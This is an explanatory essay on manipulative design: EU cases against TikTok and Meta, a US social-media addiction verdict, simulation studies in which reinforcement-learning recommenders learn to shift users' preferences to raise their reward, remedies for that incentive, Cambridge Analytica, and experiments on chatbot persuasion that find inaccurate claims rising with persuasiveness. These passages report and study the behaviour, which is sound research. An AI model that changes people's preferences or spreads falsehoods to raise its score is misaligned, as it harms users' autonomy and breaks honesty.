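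| Date | Service | Main allegation | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations fuel compulsive use | Disable infinite scroll over time; add effective screen-time breaks, including at night; adapt the recommender system |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same features fuel compulsive use | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; add effective breaks; make recommendations less engagement-oriented |
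| 6 November | TikTok's For You feed | Repeated recommendation of similar videos leads users into harmful "rabbit holes" | Give more weight to stated preferences; stop relying on viewing time; make user controls more accessible |

In February, the European Commission argued in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that a constant supply of new videos puts users' brains into "autopilot mode". It accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill. The charges against Meta, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), are much the same. Both companies are accused of assessing and reducing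 the risks badly, and the Commission does not have to prove that the features manipulated anyone.

"Autopilot" is a reasonable description of a habit, but not a measurement. The Commission's summaries refer to "scientific research" in general terms, and to internal company documents and expert interviews that outsiders cannot yet check. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a legal commentary on the July announcement, argues that the announcement's legal basis is contestable and that it is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism.

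The November findings are more specific and more relevant to manipulation. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed recommends. This may be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or weight loss rather than, say, sourdough. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because they thought the damage came from repetition. Officials kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not game them, which also makes the results hard for outsiders to judge.

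Isola (2026) examined TikTok's risk report for 2025 in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* In the report, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of some permitted material may harm well-being. Its main safeguard is "dispersion", software meant to break up runs of similar videos on sensitive themes, but the report does not disclose how much repetition TikTok tolerates. TikTok claims that the remaining risk is only medium and cites its removals of videos that broke its rules as support. Isola points out that these figures don't show whether dispersion works, because it deals with videos that TikTok leaves up.

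TikTok may have better evidence about the effects of repeated exposure than it has published. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the report, the company made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This does not prove that the feed caused his death. Comparing the control group with other users could show how repetition affects people, but outsiders do not have that comparison.

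Both companies reject the findings. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Meta replied that the Commission had overlooked its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and cap use at 15 minutes a day (ABC News, 2026, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive*).

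The Commission has not announced a final decision in any of the three cases. The companies may inspect its files and reply in writing, and earlier cases under the law have taken a year or more from this point. If the Commission rules against either company, it could fine that company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, puts the maximum for Meta at $12 billion. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, does not publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025, 6% of which is about $11 billion. The Commission is still investigating whether Instagram and Facebook also draw users into rabbit holes, and a proposed Digital Fairness Act may add duties.

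### The Los Angeles verdict

The European cases are about risks to whole populations, whereas the jury in Los Angeles had to decide what had happened to one person, a 20-year-old Californian known in court as KGM or Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later, and she testified that her compulsive use had contributed to depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

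American law makes such cases hard to bring. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online companies from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers argued that the apps themselves were defective products. They said that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters had turned the apps into a "digital casino". Michigan Public also reports that they showed the jury a Meta document according to which, to win over teenagers, the company had to "bring them in as tweens".

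On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that ten of the twelve jurors agreed, one more than the law required. The jury concluded that both companies knew their design was dangerous to minors, or likely to be, and failed to warn of the danger adequately. It awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, after deciding that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". Meta's share of the damages is 70%.

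The verdict has survived so far. In June the judge refused to overturn it (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026) and denied requests for a new trial (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Both companies have appealed (Newsradio 600 KOGO, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). Kaley's was a test case for about 2,000 other lawsuits. The second such trial in Los Angeles had reached jury selection in late October when Meta settled, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

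The main doubt about the verdict is whether social media caused Kaley's problems. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and the defence stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Children may turn to their phones because they are already unhappy. YouTube added that she had watched Shorts, its endlessly scrolling format, for an average of about a minute a day. But Shorts launched only in 2020, when she was about 14 and had been on YouTube for some eight years, which weakens this point.

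Her lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but not that the apps were the only cause or even the main one. A bad home life does not rule out such a finding, and it may even have made her more likely to get hooked. But this standard also limits what can be concluded from the verdict, since a jury can reasonably find that a design contributed to one troubled girl's depression even if it does most users little harm.

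The best evidence points to a small average effect on users' emotional well-being. In a study published in 2025, Allcott and colleagues paid some of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. The participants were adults who quit for a few weeks, so the study doesn't show how years of use affect children.

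Design is also difficult to separate from content. The jurors had instructions to ignore what Kaley had watched, but infinite scroll holds people only when the next item is likely to be worth seeing. The jury therefore assessed one part of a mechanism that also depends on the posts. The Commission's November case avoids this problem because it is about which videos the feed repeats.

### Knowing that one is scrolling

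Neither the Commission nor the jury had to decide whether endless feeds are manipulative. If manipulation has to be covert, they seem not to be. Jonas knows that he is scrolling and that the feed will not end, and he could guess that TikTok wants him to stay. On that view, the feed looks more like an ordinary temptation, such as a bowl of crisps left within reach.

However, a person can be aware of an activity without knowing how someone has engineered it. A gambler knows he is playing a slot machine but may not know that the maker has weighted the reels to produce more near misses than chance would. The four features differ on Susser and colleagues' test of whether people could easily notice an influence if they tried.

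Users can easily notice what infinite scroll and autoplay do. If manipulation has to be covert, these features are temptations, and calling them manipulation stretches the word. Notifications are also in plain view, though constant ones begin to resemble nagging. Klenk's broader account, which requires only carelessness about reasons, might include all three, since an endless feed gives users no reason to keep scrolling. But that account might be too broad, because it might also count a bar's comfortable chairs as manipulation.

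Personalised recommendations are harder to see through. Jonas may not know that lingering over a sad video prompts the app to show him more of them. He might press "not interested" and believe he has solved the problem. According to the Commission's press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), pressing the button may not be enough, because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something. If that is right, the button gives people a false belief about how much control they have, which they cannot easily correct by paying attention. This is much closer to trickery than a missing page break is. TikTok denies it and maintains that it gives users "direct and intuitive control".

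The case for intent is also stronger here than it was for Facebook's ranking weights, because product teams add autoplay and notifications so that people will watch more and come back. But wanting people to come back, as a restaurant does, is not the same as intending to bypass their judgement. The jury found that Meta and YouTube knew of a danger to children and gave too little warning of it, which supports at least a charge of recklessness.

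Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment suggests that lack of awareness is only part of the problem. Participants somewhat underestimated how much they would use the apps in future, but most used the limits when offered them, so they were at least partly aware of the apps' pull. Someone who sets a limit in the morning and regrets ignoring it at night knows they are moved by a desire they do not endorse. Their autonomy has suffered in the sense set out earlier, even if nobody has manipulated them. Explaining how the feed works would do little for such people, but a limit that is hard to dismiss might help.

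## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

Carroll and colleagues' argument is about influence that nobody chose, unlike the weight of Facebook's angry emoji or TikTok's autoplay, which people at those companies chose. A system arrives at such influence because it raises the system's score. The clearest demonstrations come from simulations, in which researchers write the rules of the users' psychology and can see exactly how the software changes the users.

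### Why changing the user can pay

Software that maximises only the next click gains nothing from what the user will be like tomorrow. This is different if it learns by reinforcement learning to maximise a total over many rounds. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts itself to collect more. The total usually has the form

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

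where each r is the reward in one round and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0, only the next click matters.

Suppose Jonas has broad interests and clicks a varied item with probability 0.5. He clicks a narrow item, such as another video about a plane crash, with probability 0.3. But each crash video narrows his interests to crashes with probability 0.5. If they narrow, he clicks later crash videos with probability 0.8. The table shows the expected number of clicks if the system shows him varied items throughout, or if it starts with one crash video and then shows whichever kind he prefers.

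| Rounds | Varied items throughout | Crash video first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 + (½ × 0.8) + (½ × 0.5) = 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 + (½ × 1.6) + (½ × 1.0) = 1.6 |

The crash video is the worse choice over one or two rounds but the better choice over three. Over 30 rounds, a system that kept showing crash videos until Jonas's interests narrowed would get about 23 clicks on average, compared with 15 from varied items. If the rounds go on forever and later clicks are discounted, the crash video is the better choice whenever γ is above about 0.57. No designer asked for Jonas to change, and the formula does not include his interests.

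Researchers analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows lead from a system's decisions, through features of the world, to its reward. One path here leads from the recommendation to Jonas's click and then to the reward, as the designers intended. Another leads from the recommendation to his later interests, his later clicks and then later rewards. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, introduced the term "instrumental control incentive". A system has such an incentive over Jonas's interests if influencing them is a means of changing its reward. The incentive requires a path of this second kind, but the path does not guarantee that manipulation increases the reward. The two-round version also has this path, yet recommending the varied item still earns more there. A chatbot that learns from users' approval has the same kind of path, since it could earn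 more reward by making users easier to please.

The diagram must include interests that the system never observes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click an article about national politics next. People's hidden interests therefore affect the clicks a recommender learns from, whether or not its designers represented those interests.

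### What the simulated systems learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender manipulating its users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. They say a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect users' later preferences.

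Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earned one point per click. It learned from five simulated users. One of them, strongly left-wing, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans added a rule that posts from the opposing wing make partisan users more likely to click posts from their own, up to a 75% chance. They did not give the recommender this rule. It used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from experience how much total reward will follow each possible action.

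With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent about the first quarter of the session trying out left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked them. For the rest of the session it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it followed the same patterns with partisan users who were not in its training. The centrist user, whom the rule did not affect, got centrist posts. The right-wing posts are hard to explain as a search for what left-wing users like, because the first quarter had already provided that information.

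However, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the strategy earned rewards similar to those of a crude policy, which chose sources at random for the first ten rounds and then kept to whichever had the best click rate. They find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy when a much safer one was available. But it also means that a company in this position could give up the manipulation and lose little reward.

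Training a recommender to look only one step ahead does not always stop it from learning to change its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between incentives that are present and those that a training method reveals to the learner. They tested this with a small game in which a learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting earns half a point more immediately but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that counts only the present round should defect, and with ordinary training the learners nearly always did. The designers wanted to rule out cooperation because it means giving up reward now to improve one's situation later.

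Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners run in parallel and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though nobody had changed the reward or told them to consider the future. Selection favoured learners that were already benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

The same happened in 20 runs of a simulated news service, each with 20 learners. Users became more interested in whatever topic the service put first, and those who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. This is partly because an accurate service shows people more of what they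 already like. But once accuracy exceeded 60%, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

Real companies also compare versions of a model and keep the best. Carroll and colleagues suggest that repeated retraining and tuning could push even systems built for short-term metrics towards long-term manipulation. For example, if a company tried 20 versions of its feed and kept the one whose users were most active a month later, it would select for anything that made users more active, including changes in their preferences or habits.

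Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure such changes and discourage them. They represented users' tastes and items as directions on a circle, and a user valued an item more the closer its direction was to their tastes. The users all started with similar tastes and gradually adopted ones they expected the feed to satisfy more easily. Their choices were more predictable in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could do better by moving them there. The long-horizon recommender moved nearly everyone to one region, and the short-horizon one had a similar but weaker effect.

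The table gives the total value of the items users chose over ten rounds, judged by three sets of tastes: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the feed had been random.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
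| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when measured by the users' original tastes. An engagement metric cannot show this because engagement depends on tastes that the recommender has helped to form.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained the version with a penalty to maximise the sum of all three measures, so it predictably had the highest sum, about 16 compared with about 6 for the version without the penalty. They describe the 30% loss of engagement as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

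On a real platform, nobody can look up users' true tastes. The researchers therefore trained a second model on 7,500 histories of what simulated users saw and chose, and used it to estimate how tastes would change under a recommender that had not yet been released. The model correctly rated the penalised version of the recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised version's total as 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33.

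All these results depend on assumptions about how people change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarisation rule on a greatly simplified version of research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can harden people's own. Krueger and colleagues built the drift in users' interests into their simulated news service, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues chose a setting in which the long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users. The simulations therefore show that common training methods can find a way of changing users that improves the system's score, if one exists, but they cannot show that real people can be changed in that way.

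Some newer simulations replace hand-written rules with language models that play the users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such users saw only action and horror films, and after more than 20 pages of recommendations they tended to rate those genres higher. People also tend to like what they see often. But the model's training data may include descriptions of that tendency, so its behaviour is weak evidence about people until someone compares it with how people behave.

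### Removing the incentive

The simplest remedy is a short horizon. A system that looks only two rounds ahead would never show Jonas a crash video in order to change him. But short horizons are harder to enforce than they seem, as the experiments with population-based training showed. Krueger and colleagues also found that Q-learning with γ at 0 kept cooperating in three of five runs of their game, even without selection between learners. And the short-horizon recommender in the table changed users' tastes as a side effect. Another drawback is that longer horizons were originally considered partly to reduce clickbait, which gets a click now and annoys the user later.

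As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues kept moving the learners between separate copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its earlier influence. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

Another approach keeps the long horizon but changes what the system gets credit for. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes that designers mark part of the world as "delicate" if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. The system then gets credit only for rewards that don't depend on its having changed the delicate part. If Jonas's interests are marked as delicate, the system's rewards are calculated as if his interests were still broad after the crash video. Over three rounds, starting with that video then earns 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.3 clicks, compared with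 1.5 for the alternative, and a longer horizon doesn't close the gap. The system can still respond if Jonas becomes interested in crashes for some other reason.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water. An agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way round, but takes the short path if the person has fallen in by accident. The objective removes the agent's incentive to cause the fall but doesn't count the fall as a harm.

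Farquhar and colleagues found the same limitation when they tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' news service. The method slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because users always became more interested in what they saw. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of people for whom the most interesting content is also content that would radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise these people would still do so by serving their interests.

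Both the penalty and the path-specific objective also require an estimate of how a person would have changed without the system's influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally use the "natural" development of someone who could see all the available content and had full control over how their preferences evolved. Nobody has data on such a person, so they used a random feed. But a random feed is not neutral, because if half the videos on a site are about football, it shows people a lot of football.

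Choosing a baseline is a value judgement, as it is with harm. Carroll and colleagues later pointed out that this is easy to overlook when the baseline is a technical setting. If Jonas would have become more hostile to his opponents without the recommender, a penalty that treats this as his natural development would discourage the system from making him more tolerant.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, add that some changes are welcome even if the recommender caused them. For example, one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, but a recipe app that made him like them could be penalised for causing an unnatural shift. They propose asking people which changes they want, which would protect second-order preferences directly, but admit that a recommender might then try to change those preferences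 too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight possible objectives for systems that can influence what people want. Each either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

The penalty does depend on value judgements, but so does leaving it out, because a system that maximises engagement alone is built on the judgement that changing a person's preferences has no downside. Using several baselines and publishing them would at least let outsiders see whether the verdict on a feed depends on which baseline the company picked.

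### Long-horizon training on real platforms

YouTube has described its use of reinforcement learning in the most detail. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports live experiments on YouTube with a method for increasing long-term engagement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes another YouTube system from 2019, which chose from about a million videos. Its main measure of success was viewing time, but it ran only part of the recommender.

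*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that YouTube launched on the page where people watch videos and then on its home page and Shorts. It ranks videos to maximise users' cumulative satisfaction, including satisfaction from later visits to other parts of the site. The first version improved YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% over the previous system, and a refinement added 0.66%. The system learns from the past few days of activity, so it has little opportunity to discover strategies that take months to work. Maximising satisfaction is better than maximising clicks, but a system still has an incentive to change its users, because it can raise their satisfaction by changing what satisfies them.

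Other platforms have similar long-term aims. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video service that weighted likes, shares and viewing time according to how they related to the time users later spent in the app. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a simpler method, without reinforcement learning, that brings people back to a platform by favouring items they are likely to save and look at again.

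Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most deployed systems, including those of Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou, still combined short-term predictions using a formula with tuned weights. *RecoMind* (2025) calls moving to reinforcement learning costly and risky for existing services.

There is much less evidence that any of these systems has learned to change real users because doing so increases its reward. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X found that the ranked feed shifted some people's political attitudes, but not that the ranking system had learned to do this for that reason.

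The most relevant recent field experiment took place on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a spring 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, until each had received one. In a sample of 200,000 people, about 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

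The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the week it ran, and use remained higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. The reminders revealed this, and the system responded with more celebrity content. If so, the recommender discovered an existing taste rather than creating one, which counts against treating the result as a real case of user tampering. A single clip of under 30 seconds does seem too short to create a new taste, but the extra videos that followed could have strengthened an existing one. Ashton and Franklin point out that it is hard to tell whether a recommender has learned about its users or changed them.

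## Targeted persuasion from Cambridge Analytica to political chatbots

Nobody told the recommender in those simulations to change its users, but advertisers and political campaigns try to change people on purpose. Carroll and colleagues exclude this use of AI from their argument. Deliberate persuasion is much easier to test than the accidental kind, and experiments on it give the best measurements so far of how much software can change a real person's mind and how much knowing that person's weak points helps.

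### The Cambridge Analytica scandal

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy and the best-known brand of SCL, a British group of companies. It told clients that it could work out voters' personalities from data and aim advertisements accordingly. It worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 American presidential race. In March 2018 a former employee, Christopher Wylie, told newspapers how the company had obtained data from Facebook.

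The data came from a personality quiz app on Facebook called thisisyourdigitallife. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built the app, and about 300,000 people used it. The fullest account of what followed is a letter to Parliament from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO explained that the app also collected data about its users' friends, unless those friends had restricted this in their privacy settings. Facebook estimated that the app gathered data on up to 87 million people. If Jonas's cousin took the quiz, Kogan could see what Jonas had liked on Facebook and estimate how outgoing or anxious he was, even if Jonas had never heard of the app.

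In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to sell such data, or predictions made from it, to SCL. A month earlier, Facebook had refused his request for extended access but left the app running for a grace period. SCL matched Kogan's records by name, date of birth and location with the voter files and consumer data it already held. The combined records covered about 30 million American voters, with scores for how often they voted, which party they favoured and their probable personality traits. Campaigns could aim advertisements at clusters of similar voters. SCL also commissioned software to help campaigns organise visits, calls and emails.

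The ICO reviewed 700 terabytes of material and found little unusual in the methods. SCL had mostly used free, common machine-learning tools on data that anyone could buy. It seems to have exaggerated when it claimed to hold 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million Americans. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had been used to build the models, and some of the company's staff doubted them. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data, perhaps including campaigns in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine which data each campaign had used. It found that the company had played no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early work on data from UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the European Union.

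Nobody has shown that this targeting changed votes, and the surviving records are probably not enough to show it. A campaign picks targets who seem winnable, so their later votes for its candidate are weak evidence that the advertisements worked. To measure the effect, the campaign would have had to leave out some targets at random and compare the two groups. To test whether the personality scores helped, it would also have needed a group that saw the same advertisements without being matched to them by personality.

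American investigators had even less evidence. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it could not obtain the company's communications because the British authorities had seized them. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, told MPs that the Senate committee had never asked her office for the evidence.

Other research gives reason to doubt that the effect was large. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and put the average effect on people's choice of candidate at about zero. A small effect could still decide a close race. The authorities punished the misuse of data, which they could prove. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* reports that Facebook paid £500,000 in Britain and that American regulators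 approved a fine of $5 billion.

Facebook had already faced questions about exploiting people's weak moments. In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that Facebook staff in Australia had prepared for a bank. It described how the company could tell from posts, photos and other activity when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless" and needed a "confidence boost". Facebook called the article misleading and said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review. Aiming advertisements at such moments would closely fit Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, but the document is evidence only that Facebook staff thought a client would like the idea.

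### Advertisements matched to personality

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested whether matching an advertisement to someone's personality works, using three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by what people had liked, but not by personality, so the researchers used likes as a proxy. A database of likes and personality tests showed, for example, that fans of the science-fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted.

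The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women, using some advertisements designed for extraverts and others for introverts. About 15 in every 100,000 women bought something after seeing an advertisement matched to their personality, compared with 10 after seeing a mismatched one. Matching increased purchases by 54% but made no difference to clicks. The second campaign promoted a crossword app and matched its advertisements to people's openness, a taste for novelty over convention. Matching increased installations by 31%. The third campaign promoted a puzzle game whose audience was already known to be introverted, so the researchers replaced the company's message, "Ready? FIRE!", with "Phew! Hard day?" and the offer of a puzzle to wind down with. The share of people who installed the game rose from 0.32% to 0.37%.

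Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned these advertisements at random. Matz and colleagues chose each audience, but Facebook's software chose which people in it saw which advertisement. Such software is designed to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond, so the women who saw a matched advertisement may already have been more likely to buy. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results.

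The figures for the crossword app provide some support for the objection. Nearly all of the effect came from people low in openness, and in that group the matched advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one only 8,926. A random split would not normally be so uneven. The two advertisements reached similar numbers of people high in openness, and matching had no detectable effect on them. The groups in the beauty campaign were similar in size, but they may still have contained different kinds of people.

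Later experiments avoided the problem by showing people advertisements in surveys, but they measured opinions instead of purchases. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky asked four British samples of 440 to 804 people to rate political advertisements. People rated advertisements that matched their personality as more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), an AI system wrote advertisements for an iPhone. When the advertisement was written for extraverts, people were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation increase in their extraversion.

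### What personal data adds to a language model

Cambridge Analytica had to sort people into groups and have someone write messages for each group. A language model can write a different message for every voter, so a 28-year-old liberal graduate and a 61-year-old religious conservative can be given different arguments. This practice, called microtargeting, seemed likely to become cheap and precise.

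Targeted persuasion has been less powerful than many people feared. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4, then a leading model, write messages on four political issues for 8,587 people, using personal details for only some of them. Targeted messages raised agreement by 4.83 percentage points and untargeted ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One explanation the researchers gave in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) is that language models do not always accurately reflect how opinions are distributed in narrow groups. A message based on a wrong prediction of what a 61-year-old conservative cares about may be less persuasive than the model's best general argument.

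Other experiments have found that personalization can increase persuasion. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues chose the best of several ready-made messages for each person. This increased persuasion by about 70% in one test, but mainly on one of two issues, and using more than one personal characteristic to choose the message brought no further gain. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those details, GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was not statistically significant.

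A far larger test found only a small benefit. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, most of which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The table shows how much various changes to the chatbot added to its effect.

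| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with one just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing from at least 12 draft replies the one predicted to persuade most (open models) | 2.32 |
| OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.50 |

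Personal data made the chatbot more persuasive, but never by as much as one point with any method tried. The content of the chatbot's messages had a far larger effect.

### Persuasion by volume of argument

The best predictor of a chatbot's persuasiveness was the number of claims it made that someone could in principle check. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructing a chatbot to supply information worked better than storytelling or appeals to the user's moral values. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, depending on the model.

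Many of the claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of them, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue from facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

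The persuasion does not seem to have come from the falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. More likely, a model asked for more and more facts runs short of true ones and gives false ones instead.

The method of choosing among draft replies is especially relevant to Carroll and colleagues' concern. It selected replies for how much they would change the user's mind, and although it was not designed to favour false ones, accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points. The drop is small, but it is a measured case in which optimising for influence increased falsehood as a side effect.

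Elections are a harder test, since most people have firmer views on candidates than on policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a leading candidate in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The samples were about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one arguing for Trump had a smaller effect on Harris voters. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

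These effects fade, but not immediately. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third remained after more than a month. The longest follow-up, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after a conversation.

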